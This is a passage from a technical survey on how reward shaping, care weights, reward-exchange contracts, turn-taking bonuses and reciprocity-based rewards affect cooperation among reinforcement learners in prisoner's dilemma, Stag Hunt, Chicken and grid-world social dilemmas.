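A learner that never explores may keep some of its starting values forever because it never tests them, and even one test may not be enough to correct them. Usui and Ueda's learner settled on the grim strategy after defecting only once against a cooperating partner, although its best reply was to always defect.

Learners that keep exploring and keep a constant learning rate α can always move to new strategies, because chance can produce a series of unusual actions long enough to change their estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to some opposing strategy, whatever the starting values. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the share of time spent in each combination also settles to a value that does not depend on the starting values.

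The proof covers only tiny learning rates. In the game used here, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, its formula requires α below one billionth. For ordinary learning rates, the evidence comes from simulations. Meylahn and Schäfer ran ten pairs of learners for 200 million rounds, each pair from a different starting table: one optimistic, one pessimistic, three with the accurate values for always defect, grim and Pavlov, and five random. They counted the starting values as forgotten if the shares of time the ten pairs spent in each main strategy differed by less than 5 percentage points.

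The smaller the learning rate α, the higher the exploration rate ε had to be for the learners to forget their starting values within 200 million rounds. The required ε grew roughly in proportion to γ/α, where γ is the discount factor. Meylahn and Schäfer used only α and ε values of at least 0.1 in their main simulations, but even then some pairs with a high γ were borderline.

Babes and colleagues' experiment was much shorter, at 40,000 rounds rather than 200 million, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02. Its shaped learner may well have had fewer bad runs because of starting values that would have stopped mattering in a much longer experiment. A temporary effect can still be enough for a designer, since few applications run for 200 million rounds under unchanged conditions.

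Once the starting values no longer affect the learners, the time they spend cooperating depends on how easily chance moves them out of each equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer estimate this from the gap between the Q-values of the two actions, in the state where the gap is smallest. The smaller the gap, the sooner a run of unusual outcomes changes which action has the higher Q-value. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore predict that the learners cooperate most of the time if this gap is larger for Pavlov than for always defect.

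For the payoffs used here, the rule predicts mostly defection. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap is 1 for always defect but only 0.38 for Pavlov. Without exploration, Pavlov's gap would be 0.8, and it would reach 1 only at γ = 1. So Pavlov is an equilibrium in this game, but the learners should leave it more easily than they leave mutual defection.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. The rule scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It was best at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half of all rounds (about 0.95) and much worse at predicting whether mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Near the dividing line, the players often spent time in states where only one cooperated.

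The prediction seems to conflict with Babes and colleagues' results, in which even the unshaped learner scored above 2.78 in half its runs. Perhaps 40,000 rounds were too few for defection to take over. The rule may also not hold for Babes and colleagues' settings, since Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations only went up to γ = 0.85 and used higher learning rates.

If the rule holds, no fixed potential can make cooperation dominate in the long run, because its effect fades along with that of the starting values. A lasting change in the payoffs could make cooperation dominate. For example, raising R from 3 to 3.4 would reverse the prediction, because the smallest gap would be 1.06 for Pavlov and 0.98 for always defect.

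The designer could also change how the agents explore. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays a near-best reply to it and regularly tests it against what the others do. If the belief fails the test, the player picks a new one at random. The player sometimes picks a new one even if the belief passes, but less often the more it expects to earn.

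Under this rule, the player who expects to earn least is the most likely to disturb the current arrangement. Wherever the group starts, it therefore spends nearly all its time near equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other well enough, with suitable settings every stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn in ordinary competition. The exploration rule determines which equilibrium the firms reach, and each firm's reward is still its own profit. But the firms are not Q-learners, and the result does not show that Q-learners would do the same.

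### Potentials that change over time

A designer who revises the potential during training, as Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result allows, can push the learners again after they have settled.

Suppose two identical learners without exploration have settled into always defecting, with estimates of 10 for defecting and 9 for cooperating, and the designer raises the potential of every state from 0 to 15. In the round of the change, each learner receives an extra 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which raises its estimate for defecting to 11.35. From then on, every reward is 1.5 lower than before the change. Sixteen rounds later, the estimate for defecting has fallen below 9, and both players cooperate. After another 14 rounds, they play Pavlov.

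The change first rewards whatever the learners are doing and only later pushes them away from it. A designer who looked only at the first few rounds would conclude that the potential had encouraged defection.

Repeating the push is harder, because the equilibria stay the same only if the potential remains bounded. The designer therefore has to lower it eventually, which can undo the cooperation. With a potential of 15 on every state, two Pavlov players with accurate estimates value cooperation after CC at 15 and defection at 14.2. If the potential drops to 0 in a single round, the reward for cooperating in that round is 3 − 15 = −12. The estimate for cooperating falls to 13.65, and both players defect in the next round. Lowering the potential by 1 per round avoids this, because the estimate for cooperating always stays above the one for defecting.

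A changing potential can thus keep influencing learners that forget their starting values. But the designer has to notice when the learners have gone back to defecting and time each change to match. And because the equilibria do not change, the learners still stop playing Pavlov as easily as they would under the game's own payoffs.

### Learners without memory

Subtracting a constant from every reward can also change the behaviour of learners that do not remember the previous round. In 2002, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied a related effect in learners that compare each payoff with an aspiration level. These learners become more likely to repeat an action if its payoff is above that level and less likely if it is below.

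In the game used here, subtracting an aspiration level of 2 from every reward lowers the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1 and for mutual defection from 1 to −1. If a Q-learner's values start at 0, mutual defection soon pushes its value for defecting below its value for cooperating, so it tries cooperating. If both players do so in the same round, each receives 1, which raises the value of cooperating and makes them likely to continue. With an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection would still give a positive reward, and they might never try cooperating. At γ = 0.9, subtracting 2 from every reward and starting all values at 0 is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting all values at 20.

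But learners without memory have no cooperative equilibrium. When both cooperate, each values cooperation at 30 under the original payoffs, while an exploratory defection is worth 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31. A learner that tries defecting often enough will come to prefer it.

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) analyze how memoryless Q-learners behave in the long run in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Without exploration, the learners eventually repeat either mutual cooperation or mutual defection forever, depending on their starting values. If they explore rarely but permanently, they spend almost all their time in mutual defection, whatever their starting values. This is because exploration by one player at a time can lead them step by step from cooperation to defection, but to escape defection both must explore at nearly the same time, which is far less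 likely.

Cooperation can take so long to break down that the breakdown hardly matters in practice. In Xu and Zhao's simulations of two competing firms with 100 possible prices, the time until competitive pricing grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor, and for some settings it exceeded ten billion rounds. Exploration caused much of the delay. When a learner tries an unprofitable price, the update adds the discounted value of its best price, so its estimate of the unprofitable price's value rises and it has to learn again that the price is unprofitable. When Xu and Zhao stoped even one of the firms from exploring unprofitable prices, the pair reached competitive pricing in a manageable time.

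How learners explore matters too. Xu and Zhao's result holds for rules such as ε-greedy, which try a bad action about as often as a nearly good one. A softmax learner rarely tries an action with a low estimated value, so it may almost never try defection once its estimate for defection has fallen far enough. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula that links the learning rate and the payoffs to whether learners without memory end up cooperating or defecting as they stop exploring. According to Xu and Zhao, he finds that mutual cooperation can be the stable outcome under softmax when learners care only about the current round. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game played by reinforcement learning*, give a condition on the payoffs and learning parameters that helps such learners cooperate.

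In all these cases, cooperation lasts only until the learners try defecting often enough to discover that it earns a higher reward. A player without memory cannot respond to its partner's last action, so it cannot punish a defection. Pavlov players can punish defection, so a more accurate estimate of the reward for defecting gives them a reason to keep cooperating.

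## Making agents value each other's rewards

A potential leaves the temptation to defect in place, so learners can lose whatever cooperation it helped them reach. A more lasting remedy is to change the incentives by making each agent's reward depend partly on its partner's. The agent then learns from

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward,

where w is its care weight. An agent with w = 0 is selfish. An agent with w = 1/2 values both rewards equally, so it behaves as if it learned from their sum. The shaping term is w × (partner's reward − own reward), and unlike a potential-based term it does not cancel over time.

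A designer who controls both agents can set both care weights. An owner who controls only one agent wants it to collect as much of the game's own reward as possible, and will accept a care weight only if it increases that reward.

### The prisoner's dilemma

With a care weight, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples learns from these rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
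|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4w |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4w | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 4 − 4w, and against a defector if 4w > 1. Both conditions give w > 1/4 because cooperating in this game lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does.

If both agents have weights above 1/4, they cooperate and earn 3 each. If only one does, it cooperates, its selfish partner learns to defect, and it earns 0. Suppose two owners choose between w = 0 and w = 0.3 for agents that will play this game without memory. Their agents then earn the following rewards from the game:

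| | Other owner chooses 0.3 | Other owner chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose 0.3** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Choose 0** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The owners now face the original prisoner's dilemma. Neither would adopt the weight without some assurance that the other would too. An owner might not notice that their agent is being exploited, because an exploited agent with w = 0.3 has a shaped reward of 1.2, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

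In the repeated game, much smaller weights can help. If both agents put weight w on each other's reward, Pavlov's threshold for γ falls from 1/2 to (1 − 4w)/2. At T = 5, where no potential can make Pavlov an equilibrium, the threshold falls from 1 to 1 − 2.5w, so at γ = 0.9 any weight above 0.04 makes Pavlov an equilibrium.

Small care weights also make Pavlov harder to leave. For selfish agents at T = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap between the two actions' values is 0.38 for Pavlov and 1 for always defect, so Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts mostly defection. If both agents have a care weight of 0.1, the gaps become 0.81 for Pavlov and 0.6 for always defect, and the rule predicts mostly cooperation.

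A weight this small is also less risky for an owner. An agent with w = 0.1 still defects against a persistent defector, because cooperating while the other defects gives it a shaped reward of only 0.4. With w = 0.3, its best reply to constant defection is to always cooperate, so the repeated game gains an equilibrium in which one agent exploits the other forever. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that giving only one agent a care weight can create such equilibria.

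### Stag Hunt

Their main result concerns Stag Hunt, where a care weight can benefit its owner even if the other agent is selfish. Cooperating in this game means hunting the stag. With the payoffs from the earlier examples, the shaped rewards are as follows:

| | Partner hunts | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 3 | 2w |
| **Defect** | 2 − 2w | 1 |

If the agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, hunting is better when

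3p + 2w(1 − p) > (2 − 2w)p + (1 − p), or p > (1 − 2w)/2.

A selfish agent will hunt only if it is more than 50% confident that its partner will too. An agent with w = 0.25 needs only 25% confidence, and one with w = 0.5 will hunt if there is any chance that its partner will.

Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple learning model to show how valuing a partner's reward changes the basins of attraction. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, plays its best reply, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner does. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds for hunting, both agents hunt and grow more confident, and if both start below, neither hunts. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses its threshold first.

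If all pairs of starting beliefs are equally likely, the outcomes divide as follows:

| Care weights | Always end up hunting | Always end up defecting | Depends on learning speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 and 0 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, one agent hunts from the start, so its selfish partner eventually becomes confident enough to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game with R > T ≥ P > S, the basin of mutual hunting grows with either player's care weight. Once one player's weight reaches (P − S)/(T − S) (1/2 here), mutual hunting is the only outcome the agents can reach unless their initial beliefs are completely certain. Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the result to larger symmetric games in which every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt.

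A selfish agent that meets a reliable cooperator will defect in the prisoner's dilemma but hunt in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, an owner may therefore gain by making its agent care about the partner's reward, even if the partner stays selfish. This can raise the agent's own payoff from 1 to 3, but only if the partner learns. Against a partner that never hunts, the agent would earn 0 instead of 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise selfish play if the partner does not adapt enough.

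In Chicken, an owner has little reason to make their agent put a large weight w on the other agent's reward if the other owner doesn't do the same. When w > 1/3, cooperating is the agent's dominant strategy, so a selfish partner defects. The agent then earns 2, less than the 2.67 it would average in the equilibrium where both agents randomise.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid giving the partner's reward a weight above 1/2. At weights up to 1/2, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if its partner gains at least as much. At higher weights, the agent may make sacrifices that lower their combined reward.

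### Experiments with one caring agent

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested learners in a Stag Hunt that paid each agent 2 if both hunted and 1 if it didn't hunt, whatever its partner did. They varied the payoff for hunting alone and gave neither, one or both agents a care weight of 1/2. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. Giving one agent the care weight helped almost as much as giving it to both.

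It did not guarantee success. By the theorem, only a weight of 1 would make hunting certain, because T equals P in this version. A weight of 1/2 only halves how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt. For example, if hunting alone gives a reward of −4, the threshold falls from 83% to 42%.

With five agents, the result depended on who played whom. Each agent chose one action and used it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents play only with a central one, giving the central agent a care weight greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt, because each outer agent's best reply depends only on the centre's action. When all five played each other, a single agent had little influence. If only that agent hunts, each of the others has one hunter among its four neighbours, too few to make hunting worthwhile for a selfish agent when hunting alone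 is costly.

Care weights did little in the weak-link game, even when all five agents had them. In this game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. The best outcome is for everyone to choose 5. But if another agent is making less effort, each extra unit of effort an agent makes reduces its own reward by 1 and benefits nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to work harder.

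Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks on games where hunting or waiting takes a sequence of moves. Three took place on a 5-by-5 grid:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, agents can collect plants worth 1 point or catch a moving stag together for 5 points each. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting pays only if the partner also waits.
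- In Escalation, both agents earn a point each time they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with its length.

They also adapted the video game Pong so that both players earned points for keeping the ball in play, and a player who missed it made the other lose points. Care weights generally helped in all four games, but they helped less when the risk was high.

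Giving only one agent a care weight helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Stag Hunt, the stag moves toward the nearest agent. During early exploration that agent tends to meet it alone, so even an agent with a care weight learns to stay away. If both agents have care weights, the second has a reason to join in and spare its partner the loss.

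So an owner cannot rely on the theorem alone in a complex game. Even if mutual hunting is an equilibrium and the partner would respond to it, the agents first have to discover it. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that a partner's rewards can make an agent's learning signal noisier, which slows learning when the agent's actions have little effect on the partner.

### How much concern a game requires

A designer who controls every agent can look for the smallest weight on others' rewards that is enough for cooperation. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player randomises or can gain by changing strategy alone.

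For the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3 + 6α ≥ 4 + 4α, so the selfishness level is 1/2. It equals the defector's gain divided by the loss to the total, (4 − 3)/(6 − 4). To convert it to a care weight, write the new payoff as

own + α(own + partner) = (1 + α) × own + α × partner.

Dividing by 1 + 2α makes the two weights add up to 1, so w = α/(1 + 2α). At α = 1/2 this gives w = 1/4, as before.

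Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead measure how selfish agents can remain and still cooperate. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation becomes dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector keeps s of the 1 it gains but loses its share, 1 − s, of the 3 it denies its partner. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 3/4, which again means w = 1/4.

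The two measures agree here, but they can differ because a dominant action is best whatever the partner does, while an equilibrium action only has to be best against the partner's equilibrium action. The table includes a second prisoner's dilemma, with T at 3.5 instead of 4.

| Game | w that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium | Selfishness level | w that makes cooperation dominant | Self-interest level |
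|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 3.5 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| Chicken | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At T = 3.5, weights between 1/7 and 2/7 turn the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the designer still has to get the agents to the better equilibrium. The Stag Hunt row is a limiting case because a lone hunter leaves the total reward at 2, the same as mutual defection. At w = 1/2, hunting is therefore never worse than defecting, but against a defector it is only equally good. Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma excludes such games.

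How much agents must value each other's rewards in larger groups depends on whether the total benefit of cooperating grows with the group. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises every other player's by 3. Apt and Schäfer's formula then gives a selfishness level of 1/2 with two players but 1/17 with seven, because each act of cooperation helps six others. If the other players instead split a total of 3, Willis and colleagues find that the self-interest level falls from 3/4 with two players to 1/3 with seven, so agents have to share more. Each agent can still value its own reward three times as much as any one other agent's, but with six others, its own reward makes up only a third of the total weight.

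Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which for two players means that no care weight below 1/2 is enough. One example is competition between two firms that choose how much to produce. At the output that maximises total profit, a firm that produces slightly more raises its own profit in proportion to the increase, while total profit falls only in proportion to the square of the increase. The smaller the increase, the larger the gain relative to the loss, so only a weight of 1/2, which counts both firms' profits equally, removes the incentive to produce more.

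### Sharing rewards by contract

A care weight changes the reward an agent learns from, but the agent's owner still receives only the game's reward. Willis and colleagues therefore doubt that self-interested parties would adopt one. Their alternative, reward exchange, is a binding agreement to transfer real reward. If both players of the prisoner's dilemma exchange 30% of their rewards, they actually receive the shaped rewards for w = 0.3. Both cooperate and receive 3 each, and an agent that cooperated alone would receive 1.2 instead of 0.

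Transferring reward can help an agent even if its partner transfers none back. Suppose agent A promises 40% of its reward to B. Cooperating lowers B's own reward by 1 but raises A's by 3, of which B gets 1.2, so B cooperates. A still prefers to defect, so it earns 4 and keeps 2.4, while B receives 1.6. Both do better than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection without the promise, but their total is only 4, compared with 6 if both cooperated. An agent's owner may accept promising a share, because it makes the partner cooperate, but refuse a care weight, because it makes the owner's own agent cooperate.

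Owners may still refuse a mutual contract. In Chicken, an owner who expects the other agent to cooperate anyway can hope for 3.5 by defecting but would get only 3 under the contract. Unlike a care weight, a contract also needs some means of enforcement and a reward that agents can transfer and value equally.

With more than two agents, a contract can require smaller transfers if it directs them to the right recipients. Willis and colleagues consider three players in a circle, each of whom can give up 1 so that one neighbour gains 3. The players can keep only 3/5 of their rewards if they share equally with everyone, but 3/4, as in the two-player game, if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

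### Measurements in larger games

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much reward learning agents have to exchange in games too complex to solve on paper. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster when more are left in the patch and never regrow once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river.

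The agents used separately trained neural networks. Willis and colleagues began with one selfish agent and added others until the group was complete. In Commons Harvest, two to four agents managed the apples well, but five or more stripped the patches, because each suffered a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps to find the highest value at which groups that had learned to be selfish would switch to cooperation. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

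| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest: group's mean reward | Clean Up: group's mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | not listed |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, agents value their own reward 2.5 times as much as any one other agent's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up, not far from the ratio of 3 in the simple prisoner's dilemma.

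The Clean Up estimate depends on the cut-off for statistical significance. Willis and colleagues excluded the result at 0.29 because it was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06, below their cut-off of 0.1. At the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range. The groups in Commons Harvest also did not reach the best possible outcome. Even when all seven agents shared rewards equally, they collected less than a single trained agent could alone.

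Willis and colleagues also started from agents that had trained alone and never met a selfish group. These agents learned to cooperate even with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. They still failed to cooperate when they shared no rewards. The measured level is therefore the amount of sharing needed to get agents out of a selfish equilibrium, and less may be enough if they have not yet settled into one.

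A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better by eating the kind that rewards everyone. Agents failed to discover this when all five trained together from the start, but they learned it when Willis and colleagues added them one at a time. Reward exchange brought no further improvement, because self-interest had already led these agents to favour the shared kind.

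In Clean Up, one agent trained with reward exchange cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If each agent keeps a quarter of its rewards and splits the rest equally among the other six, such a cleaner receives an eighth of the reward for every apple. If the six pickers are equally successful, the cleaner ends up with 12.5% of the total and each picker with about 14.6%. With care weights but no transfers, the cleaner's shaped reward might be just as high, but its owner would get nothing.

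### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

A care weight also requires an agent to observe its partner's reward, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has agents estimate that reward instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses what it learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do.

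They tested several ways of valuing other agents' rewards, including a dislike of unequal rewards, in three games: Clean Up, Commons Harvest, and Escape Room, in which some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. In all three, the best version earned the group more than selfish learning. In Escape Room and Clean Up, it did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. But in the main experiments all agents were rewarded for the same things, so an agent could use its own experience to estimate another's reward well. If their interests differ, the agent estimates what it would gain in the other's place rather than what the other gains.

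The most productive versions often left one agent with almost no reward, which is a serious problem for that agent's owner. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by keeping a record of every agent's estimated rewards across episodes and using it to reduce the value an agent placed on its own gains if it had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the role that carried a penalty.

Another option is to reward an agent for its own reputation. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, simulated Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. An agent's reputation, which ranged from 0 to 100, rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Each agent learned from a weighted average of its game payoff and its reputation. More weight on reputation generally led to more cooperation, except when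 the learning rate was extremely small or the discount factor was close to 1. The agent needs no information about its neighbours' rewards, but, as with a care weight, its owner runs the risk that it will keep cooperating with neighbours that exploit it.

### A bonus for taking turns

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied a bonus that also depends on how others fare but doesn't change the game's pure equilibria, in which no player randomises. In their simplest model, two households each choose when to run an appliance. Electricity costs more if both run at once, and moving away from the preferred time is inconvenient. The table shows costs for an inconvenience parameter of 0.5, where lower is better.

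| | Preferred time | Other time |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred time** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Other time** | 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Each household always pays less by choosing the preferred time, so in a single round both choose it and pay 1. If they take turns instead, each pays 0 in one round and 1.5 in the next, an average of 0.75. Cooperation here means alternating, because both do worst if both move to the other time.

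Perera and colleagues compared three strategies for the repeated game. One always chooses the preferred time. The other two copy the partner's last choice, but one starts with the preferred time and the other starts by giving way. When two copiers with different first moves meet, they take turns forever. Taking turns is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above 0.5, and always choosing the preferred time is an equilibrium too.

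To see which equilibrium would emerge, they simulated two large populations in which lower-cost strategies spread. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of two discount factors, starting from random mixes of strategies. At 0.51, most ended with everyone choosing the preferred time, while at 0.95 more ended with households taking turns. With a large bonus for taking turns, the populations converged to turn-taking at both discount factors, which cut costs by about 25%.

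The change follows from the payoffs to a household that gives way first, which loses out immediately and benefits only if its partner later returns the favour. Suppose all households in the other population start with the preferred time, and some copy while the rest never give way. At a discount factor of 0.51, giving way first is worthwhile only if more than 97% of them are copiers. At 0.95, 10% is enough. With the bonus, 0.5% is enough even at 0.51. The old equilibrium survives because a household gets no bonus for giving way to a partner that never does so.

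At a discount factor of 0.51, the bonus was worth 49 per round in a game where the highest cost is 2.5. By the same calculation, a bonus of about 2.2 per round would be enough to lower the required share of copiers to 10%. Unlike a potential-based reward, the bonus is never taken back. It preserves the pure equilibria only because the designers attached it to an outcome that was already a pure equilibrium.

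Perera and colleagues also tested a version of the bonus with reinforcement learners. An agent received the bonus if it had accepted a higher cost than its selfish best reply would have given, and if both its own costs and everyone else's were below their recent averages. The agent could check this from prices and total demand, without knowing the other household's preferences. Two agents with one appliance each learned to take turns. With two appliances each, they found the better of two equilibria more often than agents without the bonus.

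An owner can adopt this bonus alone without losing. When only one population had the bonus, both paid less than when neither had it. But at low discount factors the population without it gained more, because agents with the bonus were more likely to give way first. At a discount factor of 0.51, a household that gives way first pays a discounted average of 0.993 per round, and its partner pays 0.507. Compared with both insisting on the preferred time, this saves the first household less than 1% and its partner almost half. Each owner would therefore accept the bonus if the alternative were no cooperation, but would prefer that the neighbour adopt it instead.

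## Rewarding one agent for reciprocating

An agent with a large care weight keeps cooperating even with a partner that exploits it, so its owner may refuse to use it. A designer can instead reward the agent for reciprocating, that is, for helping a partner that has helped it and harming a partner that has harmed it. The partner still learns only from the game's reward, but it now has a selfish reason to cooperate because the agent's later actions depend on what the partner does.

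### The best reply to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is the simplest way to reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. A tit-for-tat player returns the favour in the next round, so cooperating with it is the better choice when

3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3.

The condition is the same after every history, so a player with γ above 1/3 does best by always cooperating.

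Tit-for-tat can also induce cooperation where Pavlov cannot. At T = 5, Pavlov punishes a defector with only one round of mutual defection, which is too mild to deter it. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating only after its partner has cooperated alone and received 0. This harsher punishment makes steady cooperation the best reply at any γ above 2/3.

It is difficult to keep the agent itself playing tit-for-tat. Once its partner always cooperates, an agent that learns from the game's reward will eventually start to exploit the partner, as the Q-learner shaped by a Pavlov potential did. The designer can prevent this with a permanent bonus of more than 1 each time the agent copies its partner's last action, which makes cooperating with a constant cooperator better than exploiting it.

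### How a Reciprocator computes its reward

Copying makes sense only if each action is clearly cooperation or defection. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces a more general agent, the Reciprocator, which judges actions by how much they help or harm the other agent.

The method starts by estimating the influence of each action. The influence of agent A's action on agent B is B's expected return after that action, minus B's expected return if A acted as it usually does, with B's own action held fixed. In practice, a neural network estimates the second term by predicting B's return without A's action as an input.

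In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates raises the other's reward by 3. If the player usually cooperates half the time, and we ignore later rounds, cooperating has an influence of +1.5 and defecting has an influence of −1.5.

The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance of the help and harm exchanged:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner

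A positive balance means that the partner has given more help than it has received. In each round the Reciprocator gets an extra reward:

reciprocal reward = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the partner

With a positive balance, this rewards the Reciprocator for helping. With a negative balance, it rewards the Reciprocator for doing harm. Here is a possible sequence, if both players usually cooperate half the time:

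| Round | Partner | Reciprocator | Reciprocal reward | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | D | C | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | D | D | 4.5 | −3 |
| 6 | C | D | 4.5 | 0 |

In round 2, defecting would have brought a reciprocal reward of −4.5. The difference of 9 outweighs the reward of 1 that the agent gives up by cooperating. In round 5 the signs reverse, so the agent gains by defecting. The balance returns to 0 once the other player has made up for the harm it did, so one offence does not lead to endless punishment.

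As a side effect, a Reciprocator could gain by exploiting its partner first and repaying it later. In the example, the unprovoked defection in round 1 created the balance that made cooperation so rewarding in round 2.

After each episode, the program multiplies the reciprocal rewards by a fixed weight, adds them to the game's rewards and trains the agent on the total with an ordinary policy-gradient method. It updates its estimates of usual behaviour only periodically, using stored episodes. If it used only the latest episode, a partner could easily manipulate the standard by which the Reciprocator judges that partner's actions.

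### What Reciprocators achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation scored about −1 and mutual defection about −2. Two plain learners, which maximised only their own rewards, averaged −1.98 against each other. When a Reciprocator replaced one of them, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the remaining plain learner −1.06, so both cooperated almost all the time.

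These agents learned from exact calculations of their expected rewards. When the agents learned from sampled games instead, the Reciprocator still led a plain learner to cooperate, but its own rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way it measures influence. As the partner cooperates more predictably, each cooperative action differs less from its usual behaviour. In the running example, a partner that cooperates 95% of the time has an influence of only 0.15 when it cooperates. The reciprocal reward shrinks, the game's reward dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. Exploitation raises the balance again, which penalises further defection, and the Reciprocator goes back to cooperating.

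In the second game, Coins, two players share a grid and each has its own colour of coin. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but taking the other player's coin penalises that player. The paper gives this penalty inconsistently, as 1 and as 2, but only 2 fits its statement that players who take coins indiscriminately earn nothing on average.

A Reciprocator led a plain learner to favour coins of the learner's own colour, and both earned positive rewards. The plain learner still picked up coins about as often as before. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 each per 32-step episode, compared with about 2 reported for an earlier method that has to model how its opponent learns.

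Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand, using 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins, and a poor choice could make the agent give up too much of the game's reward. The Reciprocator maximises its total reward within one episode, so it does not plan for how its partner will change over many episodes. Coins is an easy test of reciprocity, because an agent can often infer what the players did earlier from the current positions. Like a care weight, the method also assumes that the agent can see its partner's rewards.

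### Reciprocating without seeing the partner's reward

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, then uses its own value estimates to judge what the outcome would be worth if the two swapped places. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this value to its own and a punishing policy by subtracting it.

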